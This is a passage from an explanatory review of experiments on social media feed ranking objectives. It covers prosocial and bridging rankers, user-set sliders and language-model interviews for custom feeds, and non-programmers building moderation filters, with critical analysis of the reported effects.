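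The 2024 version of the paper reports no statistically significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but the study was too small to rule out a loss that would worry a platform. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. If the reduction in hostile posts caused these differences, it lowered the like rate by 16% and the repost rate by 38%.

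### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A one-week experiment with one objective on one platform could not show whether the effect would last or whether other objectives would work as well. Stray and colleagues studied both questions between September 2024 and February 2025 with 9,386 people, using an extension that changed feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, a network of discussion forums. They compared five rankers, programs that each apply a different objective, with a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

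Three of the rankers came from an open competition, in which a panel judged researchers' designs on scientific interest and on whether the team could run them. The panel included political scientists, psychologists, computer scientists and a scholar from an institute for peace studies, so social scientists helped choose the objectives. The organisers chose the two "bridging" rankers themselves. Both used new scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API for qualities that may help opposed groups talk to each other. Jigsaw helped pay for these two rankers, and its staff built the classifiers.

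| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or a personal story |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered posts and comments with insults, threats, stereotyping, fearmongering or moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy expectations about liberals or conservatives |
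| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 outlets rated as reliable, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of posts |

The second ranker's objective is simple enough to write out:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term is an average of several classifier scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a calm post gets 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity. Its score is 0.6 − 0.4/2 − 0.2/2 = 0.3. A furious but equally well-argued post might get 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, for a score of −0.1, and would rank well below the calm one. On average, this ranker moved a post by about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

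Some of the scores did not measure what they were named for. The team dropped the nuance score because it mostly measured comment length, and the profanity score because it flagged too many constructive comments. The team also did not systematically check the language model behind Diverse Approval against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. If that ranker had little effect, the reason may be the model's guesses rather than the idea itself.

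### Small gains and slightly worse experiences

The main outcome was an index of polarisation, which combined feeling thermometer ratings of each party with answers about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. For the experience index, people reported whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, been upset by something or seen content they thought was bad for the world on each platform.

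The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. A dagger marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
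| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| **All five, as reported** | **−0.027†** | **−0.038†** | **−0.37†** | **+0.32†** | **−0.20†** |

Taken together, the rankers lowered polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between the two parties on the thermometer narrowed by about 1.5 points, though this figure is less certain (p ≈ 0.06). About half of the change in the index seems to have come from people liking the other party more, and the rest from their liking their own party less. Someone who wanted partisans to be kinder to their opponents might not count the second half as progress.

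The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and the fall in polarisation would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing all ten. That correction may be too harsh, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and all five estimates are in the same direction. But the fall in reported experience would remain significant even after it, so the evidence that these feeds made people's time online slightly worse is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

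Most of the decline in experience came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people may dislike posts that contradict their preconceptions, and that material from strangers may have pushed out posts people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first, as a company normally would.

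The experiment had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Add News was designed to make people better informed. It didn't detectably do so, but it had the largest estimated effect on polarisation.

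Pooling the five rankers made it possible to detect an effect this small, and so to show that changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation. But no platform can install the average of five rankers, and the experiment was too small to show which one is best. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks the most promising, since it reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" without detectably worsening users' experience.

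### Did people use the platforms less?

The changes in time spent are small in minutes because the extension recorded so little use. Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Relative to those averages, the reported changes mean that time spent fell by roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Facebook's drop is smaller than the 20% drop after users got a chronological feed in 2020, but a product team would still consider it very large.

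The combined figures match those for the two bridging rankers alone almost exactly on every platform, so they probably don't reflect the other three rankers. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X and a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook. Diverse Approval accounts for much of the difference, because people whose feeds used it spent half a minute less on X each day.

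Stray and colleagues conclude that not every platform is on the Pareto frontier between benefit to society and benefit to business. Their results on X support this, because the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker lowered polarisation and held people's attention for longer. On Facebook, the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation also reduced use, which looks much more like a trade-off. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differ.

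Three or four months may also be too short to judge the effects on use. Early changes can reverse, as they did in Facebook's two-year test of quality terms, so the losses on Facebook and Reddit and the gain on X might not last.

### A feed built for Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network much like X, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to users, so researchers can test feeds there without an extension or the company's help. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or one the researchers designed, and compared the three over the eight weeks around the 2024 US election.

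The researchers' own feed also started from predicted engagement, but it re-ranked posts on political and social issues. It moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up. It also moved down posts by anyone who had already posted more than five times that day, which put them in roughly the top 1% of users by number of posts.

In a pilot, the researchers adjusted the ranking very slightly, multiplying the natural logarithm of a post's likes by a number between 0.965, for a purely toxic post, and 1.02, for a purely constructive one. A purely constructive post with 1,000 likes would score 1.02 × 6.91 = 7.05, and a purely toxic post would need about 1,480 likes to match it. Even so, toxic posts made up 2.8% of the top 250, compared with 4.3% when the researchers ranked by likes alone.

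In the main experiment, the engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and politics than the chronological feed did. The largest increases were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). People with the engagement feed also came to think their own side disliked the other party more. The researchers' feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election, people using it said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

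To the researchers' surprise, people who saw more toxic posts in the engagement feed underestimated how tolerant others on the network were of such posts. In Kellogg Insight, Brady attributes this to the angry replies that toxic posts attract, which lead readers to conclude that the community disapproves.

Brady also says there that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself" and only reduced the influence of extreme users. The published formula doesn't fit that description, because it also penalizes toxicity and rewards constructiveness, and somebody had to define both. Limiting how often one person can dominate a feed is easier to defend as neutral than judging what people write, but the team tested the two together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

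The bonus didn't work as planned, either. The researchers' feed ended up with slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed. Brady and colleagues found that about 10% of the posts their classifier called constructive also expressed moral outrage, typically by adding an indignant sentence to a reasoned argument. The engagement feed promoted outrage, so it promoted these posts too, an effect researchers could discover only by measuring what the feed showed.

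As on PolitiFeed, the chronological feed did well. It came closest to the real mix of posts on Bluesky. The researchers' feed contained too much intergroup, moral and emotional content, though less than the engagement feed. Neither of the extension experiments on X and other platforms included a chronological group, so they can't show whether a carefully designed objective works better than chronological order.

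The enjoyment ratings are encouraging, but they don't show that people would have kept using the feed. The study required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, even if they were bored.

### How large is a change of 1.5 points?

Polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-point reduction as reversing around two and a half years of that rise. Piccardi and colleagues similarly equate their effect with about three years. These comparisons are correct, but they make the effects sound larger than they are. The average gap between the parties in Stray and colleagues' survey was 40 points, so the reduction closed less than 4% of it.

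One-off treatments, such as a video or a conversation with an opponent, do better at first than re-ranked feeds. Stray and colleagues cite a review that found an average improvement of 5.4 points. But if these effects fade as fast as those in Voelkel and colleagues' megastudy, less than 2 points would remain after two weeks, which is about the effect of a re-ranked feed after three or four months. A platform can, however, apply a re-ranked feed to everyone and keep it running.

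The Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and possibly compounding. The experiment gives no evidence that they compound, since it reports a single average across the surveys before the election and in January. It also didn't follow people after their feeds went back to normal, so it can't show whether the effects lasted.

Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points and Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 measure different things, although Stray and colleagues cite the two together as a sign that the research is producing repeatable results. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, which accounts for about half of the change in Stray and colleagues' index. The experiments also reached different amounts of people's scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, where they averaged 44 minutes a day, while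 Stray and colleagues' participants averaged about nine minutes a day across all three platforms.

These results matter more if disliking the other party has harmful consequences. Stray and colleagues cite work that links this dislike, known as affective polarisation, to intolerance and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence that it is linked to undemocratic attitudes or political violence. Their own experiment changed feelings slightly but did not change support for violence. So far, this gives people who think mutual dislike is bad in itself a modest reason to adopt these objectives, but gives little reason to those who care mainly about preventing violence.

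### Who took part, and who stayed

Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many soon removed it, and the final sample consists of those who kept it for at least a week. Excluding the others can't have biased the comparison between rankers, because everyone saw an unchanged feed for at least the first two weeks.

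Later losses of participants are harder to dismiss, since only 3,739 people, or 40% of the sample, answered the last survey. It took place in January 2025, when the rankers had been running for three to four months of the six-month experiment. People with changed feeds answered the follow-up surveys at almost the same rate as the control group, which is good evidence that the rankers didn't drive people away. But the result describes people willing to keep a research extension installed for months, and others may react differently.

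About 62% of participants in Stray and colleagues' experiment were Democrats or leaned Democratic, as were 66% of Piccardi and colleagues' participants, and Bluesky's users are mostly on the left. This imbalance seems to matter little for polarisation, since the effect in Stray and colleagues' experiment was −0.026 SD among Democrats and −0.032 SD among everyone else. It may matter more for engagement, because Democrats' total time on the three platforms hardly changed, while everyone else's fell by about 0.7 minutes a day. This difference is only weakly reliable, but if it is real, time spent would fall by more than the averages suggest on a platform with a more even mix of users.

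The evidence also depends heavily on X. Among people who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarisation fell by 0.015 SD, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This group is smaller, so the estimate is less precise, and the true effect may be the same as in the full sample. But there is no good evidence yet that these objectives reduce polarisation among people who use only Facebook or Reddit.

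### Would the effect grow if a platform adopted the objective?

Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform made the change itself. A platform could change feeds on phones, where the extension couldn't reach. People who become less hostile also share fewer hostile posts, so their friends would see fewer too. And if calmer posts reached more readers, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write them. In the experiment, only the readers' feeds changed, and the people who wrote the posts didn't know about the change.

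The first of these reasons is the strongest, because it only requires re-ranking to work on phones as it does on laptops. The others depend on how people respond. Writers who want attention may learn to make an attack sound compassionate, or open it with a personal story, to get the ranking bonus for bridging. Nobody in these experiments was trying to fool the classifiers.

The effect could also be smaller if a platform adopted the objective. Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because those people's feeds contained too little politics, and an objective that moves political posts can do little for such users. Secrecy may also have strengthened the effect, as it may have on PolitiFeed. Most of Piccardi and colleagues' participants noticed no change to their feeds, but a platform might have to announce one.

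Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions on Trump and Ukraine without changing affective polarisation. A feed could also reduce hostility but shift people's opinions on policy. Policy opinions weren't among the ten main outcomes in Stray and colleagues' experiment, so a platform that adopted one of the rankers would need to check for such shifts.

Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, so that people can use such feeds without joining an experiment. The people who choose these feeds may well be those already tired of political hostility, so researchers would still have to assign the feeds at random to learn how they affect everyone else.

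## Can users write the objective of their own feed?

In the live experiments, researchers picked an objective and assigned it to people. Users could instead set the objective of their own feed, so that no expert's politics would shape another person's feed. This can't prevent harms that happen in other people's feeds, such as a campaign against someone who never sees it. Even for their own feeds, it works only if people know what they want, can express it in a form a ranker can apply, and make the effort to do so.

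Researchers have tried letting people set sliders, describe a feed in their own words, answer an interviewer's questions, and correct what software infers from their behaviour. Large platforms have also added controls, but most of these let people choose topics, which leaves the objective largely unchanged.

### Choosing topics

Instagram and Facebook call their main control Your Algorithm. According to Instagram's account of it in the Civic Tech Field Guide, the recommendation system places posts and topics at coordinates, with similar ones close together. Until recently the system could treat these coordinates only as numbers. Language models can now name a cluster of posts, for example "men's fashion", so the app can show people a list of the topics it predicts they like and let them add or remove topics.

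In October 2026 Facebook began to accept requests in plain language. Users can type what they want into a chatbot prompt, and Facebook may ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested" (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Meta gives a newly added topic extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026).

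Meta decides how large that extra weight is and how long it lasts. Suppose a ranker gives a post about pruning roses a score of 0.09, an angry argument about weedkiller 0.17 and a football clip 0.20. A user then adds gardening to their list, which raises the score of every gardening post by 0.10. The argument now ranks first at 0.27, the football clip second at 0.20 and the rose post last at 0.19. The argument still outranks the rose post because the ranker still gives replies as much weight as before. Someone would have to change that weight to put the rose post above the argument, and users can't do that with a list of topics.

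A plain-language box could in principle accept a request such as "less outrage", which is about more than topics. But the user can't see how such a request changes the score. Instagram says topics are only the start, so this may change. Substack is a newsletter platform with a feed. Its *You told us you wanted more control over your feed* (October 2026) announces dials for more or less video and for longer pieces, and a way to mute keywords. These mostly let users choose posts by format and wording, much as Your Algorithm lets them choose by subject.

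### Sliders for 19 values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues, describes sliders that do change what the ranker maximises. Each slider represents one of Schwartz's 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues also used in their study of X. The researchers gave some values plainer names, such as "equality" for "universal concern" and "reputation" for "face".

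GPT-4o, a language model, first rates every post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supports each value. The researchers checked such ratings on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. The model matched the group slightly better than one person did. Its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. A gap of about a point means that people often read different values into the same post, so a user may disagree with a rating that most raters would accept.

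Each slider runs from −1 to 1. The ranker multiplies each rating by the slider for that value and adds up the results. If someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5, a post about food-bank volunteers rated 5 for caring scores 5. A post about a millionaire's gift to a hospital, rated 4 for both caring and wealth, scores 4 − 2 = 2. Predicted engagement is used only to break ties. However, the posts come from X's For You feed, so X's ranker has already selected the pool.

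The rating scale gives 0 both to posts that contradict a value and to posts unrelated to it. Raising the slider for tolerance therefore does nothing to push an intolerant post below one that has nothing to do with tolerance.

An earlier project called Alexandria offered a library of values from six value systems, including those of the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Abraham Maslow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer Schwartz's list because his theory arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as achievement and caring, tend to conflict. Any feed has to give up some of one value to show more of another, so it helps to know where the conflicts are. Schwartz's theory helps to choose which sliders people see, but the ranking formula doesn't use the circle to settle conflicts between them. If a user sets achievement and caring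 both to 1, the ranker simply adds them.

### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

The sliders give users no real control if users can't distinguish a feed made from their settings from any other feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments with people's own X feeds to test whether they could tell the difference.

In March 2025, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then took about 270 posts from each person's For You feed and made two feeds of 20 posts, one with the top posts in X's order and the other with the top posts for a value the person held strongly. Participants saw the two feeds side by side, without labels, and said which contained more content reflecting that value. They were right in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

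Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People picked the right feed in 90% of trials for caring, 62% for independent actions and 47% for respect, though the last figure comes from only 17 trials. It is fairly obvious when a post is about caring for someone, but independent action is harder to spot, and an engagement feed may already contain plenty of posts that express it.

The second experiment, in July 2025, let 250 people set the sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move up to one, two, three, four or five sliders, or all 19. They watched a feed change as they moved the sliders, then tried to identify which feeds, built from new batches of posts, used their settings. People who changed one slider were right 73% of the time, and people who changed more than one were right 62% of the time. The comparison was unplanned, but the difference was statistically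 significant. Changing more than two sliders made little further difference.

These percentages somewhat overstate how often people recognised their feed, because a person who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. If everyone who couldn't tell guessed, people who moved one slider actually recognised their feed in about 45% of trials, and people who moved several in about 23%. Most people care about more than one value, so the rate in a real product would be closer to the lower figure.

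The sliders changed the order of the posts. For the 47 people who could move all 19, the researchers compared the new order with X's using Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is the share of all pairs of posts that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. The average was 0.06, which means that about 53% of pairs were in the same order, compared with about 50% if the posts were shuffled at random.

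The researchers conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see, but a tau of 0.06 isn't enough to support that. A formula that leaves out engagement will usually rank posts very differently from one built on engagement, whether or not the user would be happier with the result. The experiments measured recognition and effort, and the researchers didn't ask participants which of the two feeds they would rather read.

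Some evidence suggests that people set the sliders thoughtfully. For 94% of the 47 participants, the settings correlated positively with their answers to the values questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.39. The match is far from perfect, which makes sense because a person may value humility in life and still want a feed full of colleagues' achievements. Some participants with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others who could move only a few were frustrated by the limit.

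Users write only part of the objective with the sliders. They choose the weights, but a psychologist chose the values and a language model labels which posts express them. There is no slider for accurate news or better jokes.

### MySky's sliders for engagement and constructiveness

GreenEarth, the open-source project that grew out of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, runs a Bluesky feed with a different kind of slider. Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, built the feed with Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and others. It is now called MySky because most people had thought it was about climate change, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026).

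A settings panel shows each stage of the ranking. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows one example of the settings, in which 30% of the candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% are posts those accounts liked, 25% come from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% are posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. The ranker then combines two scores for each post, one for how likely the user is to engage with it and one for how constructive it is. Penalties for repeated authors and topics come last.

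By default, the engagement and constructiveness scores each have a weight of 0.5. Suppose an angry post gets 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a calm one gets 0.5 and 0.6. The calm post ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. If a user moves the sliders to 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, the angry post ranks higher, by 0.68 to 0.52. Unlike a list of topics, the sliders change what the ranker maximises. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" lets users check the effect on a particular post.

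Users still can't change what counts as constructive. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) says the score rewards qualities such as reasoning and penalises others such as moral outrage, much as the bridging rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. It also says that anger can be constructive. A user who agrees, and who thinks outrage at an injustice is often the most constructive thing in a feed, can only turn down the whole score, which would also weaken the reward for reasoning.

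The score also relies on classifiers from Perspective API, which Jigsaw is about to close, so the developers will presumably have to replace part of their definition. They plan to let people write their own definitions. *MySky*, an article by Stray on the website of AT Protocol, the technology behind Bluesky, describes a forthcoming component that uses a language model to score a post according to a user's prompt.

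### Describing a feed in words

Written requests can express conditions that sliders can't. Someone could ask for posts about public safety that also show compassion, but only when the subject is politics. A slider for each value would apply to every post, whatever its subject.

Two tools for Bluesky already work from such requests. One, Attie, comes from the team behind Bluesky. A user types a request, such as one for electronic music from people in their network, and a coding agent builds the feed, according to Slashdot's *Bluesky's Newest Product*. The other, Bonsai, is a research system. Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?* gives the example of a person who wants funny posts about dogs and news of Arsenal football club, but nothing distressing or political. A language model suggests accounts, hashtags and existing feeds to draw from, and the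 user can edit the suggestions.

In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 15 Bluesky users try the system over several weeks. Participants found new material, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and separated what they wanted to see from what they tended to engage with. This shows that some users can write the objective of their own feed, but the sample was small and came from a network already known for custom feeds, so it is weak evidence of how many would.

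A short description of a feed leaves most decisions open. A person who asks for "funny posts" hasn't said whether to include cruel jokes, jokes about politics, or puns from strangers. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They think people overestimate how well they understand their own preferences until they have to spell them out. People also imagine the feed working well, so they forget to say what it should leave out.

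### An interview that draws out what people want

Popowski and colleagues tried to close the gap with an interview conducted by the language model GPT-5. The interview covers what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and then what qualities the posts should have, such as tone or depth. The user answers one question at a time, usually with examples provided, and marks each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The interview moves to the next subject when the model judges that it has covered the current one.

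The questions often concern things people hadn't thought to mention. When one participant asked for posts about "my community", the interviewer asked which city or region that was, and the participant said north-east Ohio. Another wanted updates on the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners and, when asked about tone, said they wanted only facts, without fan excitement.

The model then turns the conversation into a long written specification, which the user can correct. Two prompts then apply it to posts. The first discards clearly irrelevant posts, and the second rates the rest from 0 to 1 by how well they fit. The researchers used separate prompts because a single prompt could still give high ratings to posts on topics the user had ruled out, based on the posts' other qualities.

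The researchers tested the method with 400 people, who each first described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview. The other half wrote a second description themselves, with a written reminder to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to avoid. Each person then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, which appeared in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

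| How people made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Own description, with written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview helped. People liked 56% of the posts in their interview feed and disliked 22%, while in the feed from their first description they liked 50% and disliked 28%. Written guidance made no reliable difference, which suggests that better instructions won't produce the same improvement. People seem to need someone, or something, to ask them questions about their particular feed.

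The interview also made people harder to please. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings than the other group even to posts based on their first description, probably because they now knew more exactly what they wanted.

Still, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description. Many of them found the interview feed repetitive. In other cases, the extra details crowded out the main request. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got more of them from the short description, because too few Star Wars posts also met the preferences added in the interview. The system drew on at most 20,000 posts, so a larger supply would help with this. People who want a balance, such as mostly news with an occasional joke, would still have a problem, because the ranker rates each post separately, without accounting for how many jokes are already in the feed.

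The study did not compare participants' feeds with an ordinary engagement-ranked or chronological feed, which is the comparison that matters most to a platform. Participants chose only between two feeds they had made themselves. They also judged the feeds within a single session, and some may have guessed which one came from the interview and favoured it because they had worked harder on it.

It is also unclear who wrote the resulting objective. One participant asked for unbiased, well-sourced news. The interview produced a specification that gave top ratings to short posts with verified facts and a link to a reputable source, and penalised capital letters, too many emojis and appeals to contact one's representatives. The participant may have welcomed each of these rules, but didn't come up with them alone. Popowski and colleagues found that people frequently echoed the interviewer's suggestions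 or even pasted them in, and they acknowledge that suggestions help to form preferences as well as express them. If the model routinely offers "political rants" as an example of something to avoid, many people could end up with less political feeds without having wanted them.

### Objectives inferred from behaviour

Software could infer people's goals from what they do instead of asking them. *Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on everyday computer tasks such as writing and planning, not on feeds. The system uses a language model to infer a person's goals from a screenshot of their work. It gives each goal a name, a short description and an importance weight from 1 to 10. It then uses the goals to produce help, such as feedback on a draft, and to choose the best of several attempts.

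In the larger experiment, 205 people each supplied two screenshots. For each screenshot, they saw the system's three most heavily weighted goals in random order and chose the most important, or typed one of their own. In 97.8% of cases, they chose a goal the system had inferred.

Lam and colleagues warn against reading this result as 97.8% accuracy, because writing a goal takes more effort than clicking on one. People may therefore still need to write their own objectives. The other figures support the warning. People chose the goal the system had weighted most heavily in only 43% of cases, the next in 30% and the last in 25%. If the system had acted on its first guess without asking, it would have pursued something other than the person's main goal more than half the time.

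The experiment gives good support for offering people a few candidate goals to choose from, and counts against expecting them to write their own from scratch. One participant in a related study started with no goals and recognised one as right only after the system displayed it. Few people wrote their own goals, but a system should keep that option for them because they may be the people whose wishes it captures least accurately.

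Feeds are a harder case because a person scrolling through one may have no goal beyond passing the time. Their clicks, pauses and replies are also the signals that engagement-based rankers often misread. A half-finished document usually shows what its writer is trying to do, and participants had picked screenshots of moments when they wanted help.

A feed can show users the objective it has inferred. For example, it could display the question "You often reply to posts about border security. Do you want more of them?", and the user could answer no. Meta does something like this for topics in Your Algorithm, where it builds a list from people's behaviour and lets them correct it. Nobody seems to have run an equivalent of Lam and colleagues' experiment for what a feed should maximise.

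### How many people use these controls?

Bluesky users can choose from thousands of custom feeds. Most people will never write one, but they can choose an objective by choosing a feed. For You, one of the most popular, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people have liked. According to Willison (2026), about 72,000 people were using it in April 2026, and its developer ran it from a gaming computer in a living room. In a week of November 2026, it gained more likes than any other custom feed on Bluesky, according to bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*.

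So even where people can pick from many objectives, a large number pick one that doesn't require them to answer any questions. For You relies on likes, which on X matched people's values much better than their replies did, so picking it isn't quite a return to the engagement feed.

MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, about 0.14% of Bluesky's more than 43 million users. Its share of active users must be higher, because many of the 43 million rarely open the app. More specialised feeds are much smaller. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) describes a feed that shows scientific papers shared by people in the user's network and has just over 1,000 daily users.

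MySky's figure counts everyone who uses the feed, including any who have never moved a slider. These people chose a feed that advertises its controls, so they may be more interested in settings than most users. But if only a few per cent of them use the settings, as on most platforms, perhaps two or three thousand have set their own weights. The objective for the rest is the developers' default of equal weights.

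## Can non-specialists write moderation rules that a model applies correctly?

Mistakes in moderation do more harm than mistakes in ranking. If a feed's ranker misranks a post, the user scrolls past it or finds it lower down, but a moderation filter may delete a harmless comment before anyone reads it or leave a threat in place. The person who writes a moderation rule therefore has to state quite precisely what should be removed, in a form that a model will apply as intended.

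People without programming skills can specify what content to moderate by labelling examples to train a classifier or by writing rules about words. They can also prompt a language model, which means describing the unwanted content to it in ordinary language.

### One filter built three ways

A woman who posts videos of her runs might want to remove comments that insult people's bodies. She would delete "You're a whale" and "Did the pavement survive?" but keep "Fat and proud, and you got me running" and "I saw a whale from that beach".

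If she labels comments as "remove" or "keep", the classifier may learn a pattern that she couldn't put into words. But it learns whatever separates the two groups. If most of the insults in her sample came from a video filmed at the beach, it may start to treat the word "beach" as a sign of an insult, and she won't be able to tell from her labels. To fix this, she has to find and label harmless comments about beaches. She also needs more jokes like the one about the pavement, and those may be rare.

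A rule that deletes every comment containing "fat" or "whale" catches the first insult, but it also deletes both harmless comments and misses the pavement joke, which contains neither word. She could make an exception for "proud", but then "Fat and proud of it? Disgusting" would get through. A filter that matches strings of letters can even block a harmless word that happens to contain one. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 people in the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched four letters in the town's name.

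A good language model with the prompt "Remove insults about a person's body" would probably get all four comments right. It is less reliable on comments that the prompt doesn't settle, such as "You look so thin!", which may please one runner and hurt another who is recovering from an eating disorder. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 social media users. One said that the same sentence can be body shaming in one context and a compliment in another, and another worried that a body-shaming filter would remove posts about "fat empowerment". The runner has to decide what she wants and write it in the prompt, for example "Remove all remarks about other people's weight, even kind ones, but keep what people say about their own."

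### A comparison with 37 non-programmers

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people with no programming experience try all three methods. Most were undergraduates at two American universities. They imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and they built filters for real comments on three gun control videos from a left-leaning news show.

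Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers used these labels as that person's answer key. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each tool, in random order. In the labelling tool, they labelled the comments whose classification was least certain. The rule tool suggested similar phrases and caught misspellings. The prompting tool ran on a version of GPT-4, suggested rewordings of descriptions and let people add examples.

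The researchers measured precision, the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed, and recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught. F1 combines the two. The table compares rules and prompts with labelling after 15 minutes. A dagger marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Comments reviewed | People found it easiest when their preferences were |
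|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | – | – | – | 133 | intuitive but hard to define |
| Rules | +0.10† | −0.03 | +0.04 | 127 | about a specific topic or event |
| Prompting | +0.07 | +0.21† | +0.14† | 53 | clear and general |

Prompting caught far more of what people wanted to remove and had a significantly higher F1 than rules. Yet the three methods did not differ in accuracy, the share of all comments handled correctly. For example, if 35 of 100 comments are unwanted, which was about the average in the study, one filter might remove 13 unwanted and 6 harmless comments, while another removes 21 unwanted and 14 harmless ones. Each makes 28 mistakes, so both are 72% accurate, but the first has an F1 of 0.48 and the second 0.60. Someone who mainly fears deleting harmless comments could reasonably prefer the first.

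With prompting, participants on average came within 5% of their best F1 in about five minutes, not counting time spent waiting for the model.

Even so, participants had no clear favourite when they ranked the tools for real-life use. They found labelling less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. One participant agreed that prompts were better at catching things but preferred rules because they knew what went into them.

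The labelling tool used a fairly simple classifier, so the comparison is better evidence about these three tools than about labelling in general. A current language model might learn much more from the same labels. The study also had few participants, and all the comments were about American politics.

### Why a first attempt is hard to improve

Participants struggled to refine their filters with all three tools. When they labelled comments, they couldn't tell which labels had caused a mistake. They also had to wait for useful examples, and one participant who wanted to remove calls for violence couldn't find any to label. The rule tool showed which phrase had triggered a removal, but deleting that phrase from the filter would let real insults through, because the same phrase was harmless in one comment and abusive in another.

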